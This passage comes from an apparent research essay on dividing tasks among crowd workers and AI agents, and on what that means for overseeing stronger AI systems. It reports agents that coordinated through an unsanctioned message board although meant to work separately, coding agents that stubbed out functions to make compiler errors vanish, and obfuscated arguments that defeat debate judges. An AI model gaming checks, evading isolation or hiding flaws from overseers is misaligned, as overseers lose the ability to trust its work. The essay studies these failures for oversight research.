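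The best way to spend the money therefore depends on the type of error. More calls to the same model cheaply remove random slips, but not a mistake that the model usually makes. A different model may avoid that mistake. Code is better still when it can test the answer, for example by checking that a quotation appears in the source. If the notes omitted something, the money is better spent on letting a worker read the original, because more votes on the same notes will repeat the mistake.

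Human checks are most useful for errors that models share and people don't. When He and colleagues combined a crowd's labels with GPT-4's, they found such errors. In the 100-step chain with half of the errors shared, suppose one person checks each majority answer and catches about half of the shared errors, roughly the rate at which Soylent's verifiers caught ungrammatical edits. If someone then corrects every error caught, the chain succeeds about 78% of the time, up from 60%. The checks cost about $29 for the whole chain. Soylent's verifiers also rejected one good edit in six, so a similar checker would raise about 17 false alarms, and someone would have to recheck those steps.

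### Workers who were supposed to be separate

Workers can also share errors because they talk to one another. Crowd researchers usually treated workers as independent, and the calculations for voting depend on that. *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network*, by Gray, Suri and colleagues, used interviews and fieldwork to show that many workers helped one another. Workers shared the administrative work that the sites left to them, passed on news of well-paid tasks and honest employers, and kept each other company. According to Microsoft Research, the team had not planned to measure how workers shared tasks until the interviews revealed that they did.

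A larger study, Vaughan's *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, tried to map these contacts with a paid task in which over 10,000 workers reported which other workers they communicated with. A large share appeared to be independent, and the rest formed a substantial network.

The votes in older crowd experiments may still have been useful, because telling a friend about a well-paid task doesn't make both people give the same answer. But if they also discuss their answers, two votes may carry little more information than one. Few published workflows would have revealed this, because software such as Soylent's could stop workers from voting on their own edits but could not detect conversations elsewhere.

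A program can isolate model calls more strictly than any crowd site could isolate its workers, by giving each call its own context and no way to reach the others. The calls still share their training, and usually their instructions and notes, so they can make the same mistake without communicating.

Agents with access to tools may not stay isolated either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes AI agents that were supposed to work separately but coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. A developer who relies on independent votes from such agents has to check what each agent can read and write, as well as how often their errors coincide.

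## Which tasks can be divided, and who divides them

Even in a pipeline with good notes and many votes, somebody first has to split the task into pieces that workers can do separately. Wentworth doubts that most hard tasks have such pieces. If he is right, the relay failed mainly because of the kind of problem the workers were given, and better workers would have failed too.

### How many subproblems have to divide

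Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, but he thinks one subproblem that doesn't divide would make a plan for AI alignment fail. Such a plan splits subproblems into further subproblems, so it would work only if the large majority of real-world problems that require thought were divisible.

This requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the plan contains 200 subproblems and each has a 99% chance of dividing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them divide is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

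However, more capable workers can help even when a task is hard to divide, because a subproblem needs dividing only if it is too large for one worker. An HCH tree stops splitting when it reaches questions that a person can answer alone. Checking the bus-lane report might be impossible to divide well, but a model that can read all hundred pages in one call doesn't need to divide it. If more capable workers could do nine out of ten of the hard-to-divide subproblems whole, only 0.1% of subproblems would still block the plan, and its chance of success would rise to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%.

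### From "people divide it badly" to "it cannot be divided"

Wentworth's evidence consists mostly of cases where people divided work badly. A commenter said that trading real-world examples for and against division was an endless and uninteresting game. Wentworth answered that existing cases provide far more evidence than any other source, with far less effort. He added that an endless stream of problems that people are bad at dividing would be enough to rule out the approach.

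That is a reasonable argument against an HCH tree built from imitators of people. If no person can find a good way to split a problem, the imitators won't find one either, even if one exists.

It is less convincing about pipelines in general, because a designer who has studied a task for weeks may find a division that workers would miss. For example, somebody who knows about the faulty flag in the 41-player relay can easily write a subtask that would expose it, such as "run the program on a number that starts with 3 and check that it records the digit 3". A newcomer could probably do that subtask in ten minutes, but nobody wrote it during the relay.

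A task is hard to divide when each worker needs to know a lot about the other workers' pieces, whether the pieces are done in sequence or in parallel. The moves in the Tower of Hanoi have to happen in order, but Meyerson and colleagues could give each move to a separate language model call because so little information had to be passed on.

### Steps that the designer supplied

EleutherAI, a research group, ran an early test of factored cognition with GPT-3. The group chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it. The model had to evaluate expressions such as ((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1), where the inner brackets must be evaluated first.

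The direct prompt contained ten examples with only their answers. The stepwise prompt also included each intermediate step, so the experimenters had already decided how to divide the problem. GPT-3 had to copy the pattern and do each small calculation.

| Levels of nesting | Correct, direct | Correct, stepwise | Steps wrong | Malformed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 33.8% | 4.5% |
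| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 59.3% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 79.6% | 46.3% |

The stepwise version also gave the model more text to process, and so more computation. To check whether this explained the gain, EleutherAI padded the direct version with blank space to the length of the stepwise one. The padded version did slightly worse than the unpadded one, so the written steps themselves seem to have helped.

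In this test, a single call wrote all the steps, with its earlier work in context. A second test, by EleutherAI, was closer to factored cognition. It defined functions in terms of other functions, and used separate prompts for listing the values GPT-3 needed and for combining them. With one level of functions, the divided version was right 22.0% of the time and the direct version 2.8%. With three levels, the scores were 0.9% and zero. GPT-3 wrote the subquestions itself, but it followed examples that showed exactly how to write them.

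The third test used MathQA, a collection of word problems that no single procedure can solve. Each problem had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, whether or not its prompt included worked explanations. EleutherAI suspects that the explanations skipped the conceptual leaps that turn a story into a calculation. The result is consistent with the idea that finding the steps is the hard part. But the individual steps were also harder and the explanations were often messy, so the test can't separate these causes.

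The score of 17.2% on triple-nested arithmetic was due to the model's limitations, not to any difficulty in dividing the task. Nearly half of the model's outputs at that depth were malformed, mostly because of unbalanced brackets. Later models rarely have trouble with a task like this. In a test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could do more than 2,000 additions in one turn.

Such faults persisted in later agent teams. *MASLab* (2025) examined a framework in which a model must first list the agents to recruit, in a fixed format. With a fairly small Qwen model, formatting errors accounted for more than half of the failures on two of three tests. Such results provide very little evidence about which tasks can be divided.

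### Teams compared with a single agent

A better test gives a team and a single agent the same task, the same tools and a similar budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using six kinds of task and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They matched the total number of working rounds, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone.

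The study tested four kinds of team. In the first, the agents never communicated, and a final step joined their reports. In the second, an orchestrator split the task, handed out the parts and checked the results. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between members.

| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's score | Change from single agent, worst to best team |
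|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%, but the results for finance and Minecraft were far from it. The smaller differences may be due to chance, especially for the software and command-line tasks, where each combination of model and team attempted only 20 problems.

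In financial analysis, the agents under an orchestrator could separately examine news and regulation, company filings, and the effects on operations. A single agent searched sequentially and not widely enough. But agents that never communicated still improved on the single agent by 57%, so much of the benefit seems to have come from having several agents search at once, and a smaller part from the orchestrator's planning and checking.

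The Minecraft teams failed partly because they divided work that didn't need dividing. A single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The messages between them took up rounds that the third agent could have used for the task.

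Kim and colleagues explain the difference by saying that an analyst can study parts of the finance task independently, while each crafting step in Minecraft depends on the one before. This is plausible, but they couldn't have predicted the difference from their own measure of task complexity, on which finance scored 0.41 and Minecraft 0.42 on a scale from zero to one. They reached the explanation by reading records of what the agents did. If researchers can tell that a task divides well only after a team has done well at it, they can't use divisibility to predict the result.

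The single agent's score is a more practical guide. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The rule is approximate, since one kind of team did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Their full statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations they held back, although these came from the same six benchmarks. If the 45% rule continues to hold, dividing will help with fewer tasks as models get stronger.

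Teams also needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance, depending on how much they communicated. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a limit on efficient team size in web development. Token use per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose, while total use kept increasing. This finding covers only token use, so it doesn't show whether the larger teams built better software.

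### Lead agents that write the split

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which the models divide the task themselves. A lead agent reads the user's question, plans the research and writes subtasks for other agents, which search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of agents that used the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%.

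One test question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task divides easily, because each company's board can be found without knowing any other company's. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed to find the answer.

The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On a separate test of hard web searches, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so the 90.2% gain could be due largely to extra searching. When Kim and colleagues held the budget roughly equal, their best team gained only 9% on web research, although their questions may have been harder to divide.

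At first, the lead agent delegated badly, sometimes launching 50 helpers for a simple question. When it gave a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one helper studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers then taught it to give each helper a goal, an output format, advice about sources and clear limits. They also set rules for how many helpers to use. A simple factual question gets one agent, a direct comparison gets two to four, and complex research may get more than ten.

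The model therefore split each task itself, using a method that people had worked out. This resembles Saunders's worker with a manual. It shows that a modest manual can be enough for broad searches, where a poor split mostly wastes effort or leaves a gap. At the time, Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for such teams because agents could do fewer parts of it in parallel.

### Faults in the plan

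Some researchers have used the failures of agent teams to argue that better models won't be enough. The most cited study is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), they tested seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks and found that teams often did only slightly better than single agents. They attributed about 42% of the failures to how people had specified and designed the system, and about 37% to agents misunderstanding one another or failing to pass on information. The rest involved checking the work or knowing when to stop. Simple changes to prompts did not fix the failures.

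*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient". They compare agent teams with organisations of capable people that fail because of a bad structure. Wentworth makes a similar argument, but they attribute much of the failure to the plan, while he doubts that many tasks have a good plan at all. If the failures come from an ambiguous role or a missing rule about when to stop, a better designer can fix them.

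One such flaw appears in ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. One of its agents analyses what the customer wants, but *E2Edev* (2025) found that the agent that writes the code never receives the detailed requirements, only general guidance from an agent playing an executive. The finished programs left out requirements about as badly as programs from a model that had no analysis. The coding agent could probably have met more requirements if the designers had given it the list.

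The percentages also make the causes look more separate than they are. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. A vague role may do no harm if the model is strong enough to detect the ambiguity and request clarification. If a weaker model fails in the same role, either a better plan or a better worker would have prevented the failure.

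Even when the plan is sound, dividing the work may not be worthwhile. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that single agents with the same tools and retrieved information often match or beat teams at much lower cost.

### Half a million lines of code

Two accounts from the summer of 2026 show how much more agents could do when a task had clear parts and a way to check them. The first, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), describes translating Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Jarred Sumner used about 50 agent workflows to produce a working Rust version in 11 days.

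Sumner created Bun, and he planned the division with help from Claude:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the results down as a guide. Other agents worked out how the new program should manage its memory.
2. He tried the method on three files and then ran it on all 1,448. For each file, one agent translated the code, two looked for mistakes and another applied corrections.
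3. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A workflow grouped them by section of the program and shared them among as many as 64 agents.
4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The original Zig program made this division possible because it showed exactly what the Rust version should do, so an agent could translate a file without knowing why Bun needed it. The boundaries between files came from years of earlier work, beginning with a first version that Sumner wrote. Some of those boundaries didn't suit Rust. Sumner wanted about 100 parts that the compiler could process separately, but some of them had circular dependencies, so he ran another workflow to decide where the code belonged.

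The agents could use tests to check whether the assembled program behaved correctly. The tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions, and a full run on one system made more than a million checks. The relay had no similar check until somebody submitted a final answer. A failing test also creates a new subtask, so nobody has to understand the whole program to decide what to do next.

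These checks could still miss faulty work. When Sumner asked the agents to make every part compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which removed the error messages without doing the work. He had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The finished version also introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, mostly from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily make the same mistake as the translator.

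The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, and more than 90% of what they read was text the system had stored from earlier calls. This is a very large handoff overhead compared with the relay's, but Sumner estimates that three engineers who already knew the program would have needed a year to do the same work.

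Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found independent evidence that the result is in use. He searched a released copy of Anthropic's coding assistant and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new version.

### Research questions without a test

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents much less structure. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write a paper on each. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and computing power for experiments, and they could give work to subagents. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

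The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers liked the agents' initial hypotheses, which resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six.

The agents' main failures were in deciding what to do next. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other dismissed six approaches within 14 hours, based on weak experiments, and never changed direction. A subagent that reviewed the drafts never recommended accepting them and raised many of the faults human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Serious objections had appeared in the same list as minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

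This failure differs from the relay's because the agents still had time and had spent less than half their money. They could also have started again by giving a subagent a context with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. The model spent its $3,000 in just over two days, and its paper had most of the same weaknesses.

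The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them had publicly doubted that AI would soon automate AI research.

These two projects don't establish that translating code divides well and research doesn't. Tests probably explain part of the contrast, since automated tests can't measure whether an experiment is interesting or a hypothesis deserves another week. Kirgis and colleagues mention that a similar arrangement, with an earlier Claude model, had built and released a phone app without help, which fits the idea that agents do better when success is easier to check. But the projects also differed in their models, budgets and human supervision. Sumner watched his workflows for most of the 11 days and corrected them when they went wrong, while Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix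 a software bug, extend the deadline and request clearer writing.

Neither project compared divided work with undivided work. Sumner ran up to 64 agents for 11 days, or at most 704 days of work for one agent at the same speed. Division clearly saved time, but we can't tell from his account whether it produced better code than one agent would have written more slowly. In the research projects, a lead agent decided how much to delegate and when to give up on an idea. The results show that these agents managed open-ended research badly. A researcher could instead have written a plan that gave each of the six hypotheses to a fresh agent and required a proper experiment before anyone dropped it. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test such a plan, so we don't know whether somebody else could have divided the research well.

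## What the crowd evidence implies for overseeing stronger AI systems

Researchers proposed amplification so that people could oversee AI systems on tasks too hard for one person to judge. Good answers are only part of that job. A developer who divides work for the sake of oversight might want any of three things from a pipeline:

1. Its answers are right.
2. A person can check the steps behind an answer.
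3. Its answers stay trustworthy even if some workers try to mislead.

A pipeline can achieve one of these without the others. A single call might read the whole bus-lane report and give the right verdict without producing any steps a person could check. Thirty short findings with page numbers are easy to check even if several are wrong. A pipeline that works well with honest workers could fail if a worker deliberately picks misleading quotations.

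Crowd experiments mostly measured whether the answers were right, and that evidence becomes less useful as models replace the workers. Their evidence about checking should stay useful longer, because people may still check the work after models do everything else. In Soylent, for example, the verifiers missed about half of the ungrammatical edits, and better editors would not have made them more attentive.

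Crowdsourcing studies provide little evidence about deliberate deception. Careless workers on Mechanical Turk wanted their fee and had nothing to gain from getting a particular wrong answer accepted. AI safety researchers came closer to studying deception in two sets of experiments, in which they asked people to argue for false claims.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could tell true claims about a film review from false ones when each person saw only one step of the argument. The procedure was as follows:

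1. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert thought at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
2. The same expert built an argument for the claim from quotations and, in the longer version, subclaims. A second expert who had read the review added quotations against each step.
3. Judges who had not read the review looked at a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged every step.
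4. Ought combined the estimates for each step and accepted the claim only if every step passed.

At depth zero, judges saw only the claim. At depth one, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth two, some judges decided whether the subclaims, if true, would support the main claim, and others decided whether the quotations supported a subclaim. Depth-two arguments averaged about four steps.

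Judges who saw only the claim could not guess the answers. When they had to choose between true and false, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims, which is no better than chance. The results improved once they saw evidence:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| One | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Two | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

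Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so for each depth it chose settings at which more than 80% of the accepted claims were true. It chose them after seeing the data, so the table shows the method at its best. With a different way of combining the estimates, accuracy at depth two fell to 55%. The judges disagreed so much about individual steps that the result depended heavily on how the estimates were combined.

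Depth two did only slightly better than depth one, and Ought says its results don't show whether the difference is real. Some depth-two judges also saw more text. This leaves open whether deeper trees can handle harder questions, which is the most important question because factored cognition relies on it.

The method rejected most of the valid arguments. Even with the best settings at depth two, it rejected 14 of 24 true claims. Because every step must pass, the problem gets worse as arguments get longer. If each sound step has an independent 85% chance of passing, a sound four-step argument passes about 52% of the time and a 20-step one about 4%.

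Ought examined the errors under a middling setting, which rejected 12 true claims and accepted nine false ones. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, and better preparation might prevent such mistakes. But in six cases the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer can describe a film's scenes with obvious sympathy for a whole paragraph without directly praising the film, so no short quotation conveys the approval. Ought expected larger trees to help with such evidence.

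In eight of the nine false claims that passed, judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning immature people in their twenties. The evidence for their age was scattered through the review, and the opposing expert could not fit it into a 200-character quotation. The same difficulty arose with pages 12 and 80 of the bus-lane report, but here the missing context misled the person checking the work.

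Ought lists several reasons for caution. Its employees wrote the claims and arguments, knew what the experiment was for, and were told to choose claims that suited depth-two arguments. The claims also stayed close to the text. Some judges saw several steps of one argument, although Ought tried to prevent this and excluded judgements from people who reported that it had affected them. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment. Ought hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth and to move on to whole collections of books. Wei Dai later wrote in a comment below *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that he couldn't find anything more recent.

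A strong model could probably build better arguments than some of Ought's experts did, but it would not necessarily help a person notice what an argument had left out.

### Why withhold context from a model that could use it

Stuhlmüller's reason for limiting model workers' context, even when they could read everything, is that he wants written reasoning that is readable, complete and actually responsible for the conclusion. If a model reads the bus-lane report in one call, lists five findings and concludes that the headline claim is well supported, it may have relied on the report's confident summary and added the findings afterwards. A person who checked all five findings would then learn little about how the model reached its conclusion.

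If the last model call is given only the five findings, it can't rely on the summary. Anything it uses from the report must come through text that other calls wrote, so withholding context makes its answer depend on written steps that a person can read.

Asking a model to explain itself does not give the same assurance. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, as a sufficient explanation without further verification.

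*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) measured how much a model's answers depended on its written reasoning. It compared ordinary chain of thought with two methods that split a question into subquestions. In one, the model answered all the subquestions in a single call, and in the other it answered each in a fresh context. Corrupting the written reasoning changed the final answer 9.6% of the time with chain of thought, 28.7% with subquestions in one call and 33.6% with fresh contexts. Splitting the question into subquestions therefore accounted for most of the increase.

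Fresh contexts helped more when the prompt contained material that could bias the model. Such material lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points with fresh contexts, 11.3 with chain of thought, and 16.0 with subquestions in one call. But chain of thought produced the most correct answers. These were 2023 models, so the exact figures matter less than the trade-off between accuracy and reasoning that a person can rely on.

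Withholding context is only a partial safeguard. A worker keeps what it learned in training, so it might remember a published report that nobody showed it. The model call that writes the subquestions receives the overall question and can word the subquestions to favour one answer. Small contexts should make deception harder to coordinate, because a worker that sees one page may not have enough information to work out which lie would help. That protection fails if the workers find another way to communicate, as the agents METR investigated did.

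### What stronger workers take away

Most remedies for lost context give workers more to read. Cognition copied a weaker model's entire context to a stronger one, and Zhang and colleagues let the main model search the whole input. This can restore a pipeline's performance, but an answer may then depend on anything in a very long text. The person checking the answer has to either read the text or trust the worker's account of what mattered in it.

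Suppose a single call correctly judges 95% of reports like the bus-lane one, and a pipeline of 60 small steps correctly judges 85%. A person can check each step in a minute, so checking the pipeline's work takes an hour, while checking the single call takes a day of reading. If the person corrects half of the pipeline's wrong verdicts without changing any correct ones, the pipeline's accuracy rises to 92.5%, which is still below the unchecked call's 95%.

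The single call is the better choice for someone who only wants right answers. The case for small steps is stronger when the 95% accuracy might not hold, for example because nobody can measure accuracy on the questions that matter most, or because the model might behave differently when a wrong answer serves some purpose of its own. Developers then give up some accuracy to see how an answer was produced. As whole-task models improve, dividing the work means giving up more accuracy, and the commercial pressure to stop doing it becomes harder to resist.

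Breaking work into small steps doesn't guarantee that anyone can check all of it. At a minute per move, a person would need about 17,500 hours, or nearly nine years of full-time work, to check the million-move Tower of Hanoi solution. If one move were wrong, checking 1,000 at random would have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. Making the steps simpler also increases their number. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system may be unable even to produce the version of a computation that people can judge, even when the version an AI can judge is short.

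Wentworth takes this to its extreme by pointing out that people in some versions of HCH could each act as a transistor, a simple electronic switch, and together form a computer that runs any program, including a powerful AI. Each person's step would be trivial to check. He calls this entirely useless for alignment, because nobody could learn whether the program was safe by checking the switches. Showing that a tree of people can solve hard problems is therefore not enough for alignment. The person reading the steps must also be able to understand them, which is why the Factored Cognition Hypothesis requires pieces that are interpretable as well as small.

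A designer could compromise by having one worker read everything and quote the evidence, and another judge only those quotations. This keeps the final judgement checkable, but it is likely to fail where Ought's arguments failed, on claims whose support doesn't fit into short quotations. It also lets a misleading worker control what the judge sees.

### Flaws that neither side can find

One way to handle misleading workers is to have a second worker look for their mistakes. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Debaters can split a large argument into subclaims and narrow their disagreement to a single subclaim small enough for a person to judge.

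*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates with people as both debaters and judges, many of them about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano found ways to counter several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasive answers and ambiguous wording. They could not find a way to counter what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument by the dishonest debater that both debaters know must contain a mistake, though neither knows where.

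Their simplest example concerns a very large number called RSA-2048. Known tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can keep splitting the ranges. Ten rounds of halving would leave 1,024 of them, and since the number has two prime factors, at most two of the ranges contain one. An objection to a range picked at random would be right about 0.2% of the time at best.

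The judge can't simply side with whoever says they suspect a hidden mistake, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument whose steps nearly always hold up when checked.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the example with factors would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. But as far as they could tell, a debater could construct less recognisable versions for every physics question they had been studying. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would be true if the dishonest answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeats. The accumulated false subclaims make almost anything easy to defend.

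They don't report how often the tactic fooled judges, so the result shows that people can build such arguments but not how common the arguments would be. They think the tactic may limit amplification as well as debate. An answer that rests on thousands of subanswers can be wrong because of one of them, and the helpers may be unable to say which. A judge can then trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough to hold up despite several.

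Stronger models help with flaws that they can find, as they might have with the relay's faulty flag. But in an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has as much trouble finding the flaw as the judge does.

### A debater who gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply with a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. They call the debaters Alice and Bob:

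1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her case into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until a person can judge one directly.

Alice earns points at the start for how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, and then for showing where his probabilities are wrong. Suppose one of her ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller subclaims, his next error is about one percentage point. Bob can therefore keep Alice's gains very small without finding the mistake.

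Under stated assumptions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can win against any Bob, and that Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average, even one who hides the flaws in her argument, without using vastly more computation than she does. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they note that an earlier preprint had an error in the main theorem, which they have since corrected.

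A suitable argument has to be stable. If the answer to each subclaim changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the whole must change with probability at most ρε, for some small ρ. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds do. Overturning the majority would require flaws in a quarter of the supportive studies, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be true has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn it.

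The protocol rejects honest arguments that are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Ought similarly chose to reject many true claims in order to accept few false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues sensibly argue that people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. But some true and important conclusions may have no stable argument that people can follow, and the protocol can't recover them.

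Two other conditions may be hard to meet. Alice has to know the answer to every subclaim her honest argument uses. The guarantee is also practical only for splits into few subclaims, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each split. That factor is about 33,000 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten.

The proof also assumes that the person's final judgement is correct. Ought's judges often disagreed about single steps. Barnes and Christiano found that judges sometimes needed at least 99% confidence in a small claim to favour the honest side, and called this probably unreasonable. Better protocols can reduce the number of judgements a person has to make, but the result then depends more on each one.

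### Overseers with the same blind spots

A developer could avoid human judges by having models check other models, but shared errors make this less reliable than it looks. Suppose a model makes five mistakes in 100 steps, and an overseer misses one mistake in ten at random. On average, half a mistake gets through. If the overseer shares half of the model's mistakes, always misses those, and still misses one in ten of the rest, nearly three get through on average.

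In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. The researchers measured how much each model's answers and mistakes overlapped with each judge's on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

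Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Judges still favored similar models after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. Using a judge from another company is therefore not enough if its errors are similar.

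Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did with other data. All of these models are now old, the questions were multiple-choice, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish what causes the correlation. If the trend continues, model overseers will have more trouble catching the mistakes that people also find hardest to spot.

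Adding a critic helps some model judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found gains on code and logic tasks only when both the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairings that showed no benefit, judges did much less checking after a critique. A single critique provided most of the benefit of a full debate, so adding this step to a pipeline takes little compute.

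### People as judges in recent experiments

People can still help oversee models because their errors differ from the models'. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. The errors of three-person groups correlated at 0.41 with a model's errors, while the errors of two models from different companies correlated at 0.60.

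The groups were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, the groups were right and Sonnet was wrong, so an ideal rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and methods but could not find such a rule. Even the best rule for each combination did slightly worse on average than whichever of the two was better on its own.

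They also tested a form of help that resembles amplification with the roles partly reversed. A model split the task into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The person could edit those answers and filled in the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a response for the person to review.

With the model's help, people's overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on items that the model got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. They also recognised detailed unsafe plans less often, 84.9% of the time with help and 89.7% without. On one set of questions, the model had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't establish that the help caused the difference. The pattern is still worrying for oversight, because human judgement is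 useful when it corrects the model's errors, and people corrected fewer of them with help.

How a model presents its help may matter more than how finely it splits the task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found in a fact-checking study that people relied too much on a model that showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. Stuhlmüller withholds context so that a worker can't bypass the written steps, and withholding the model's verdict may similarly keep a person from skipping the evidence.

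Evidence alone doesn't always help either. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after doing their own online research, even when the answers were wrong. They tested only simple forms of oversight and say their results provide little evidence about how promising oversight is in general.

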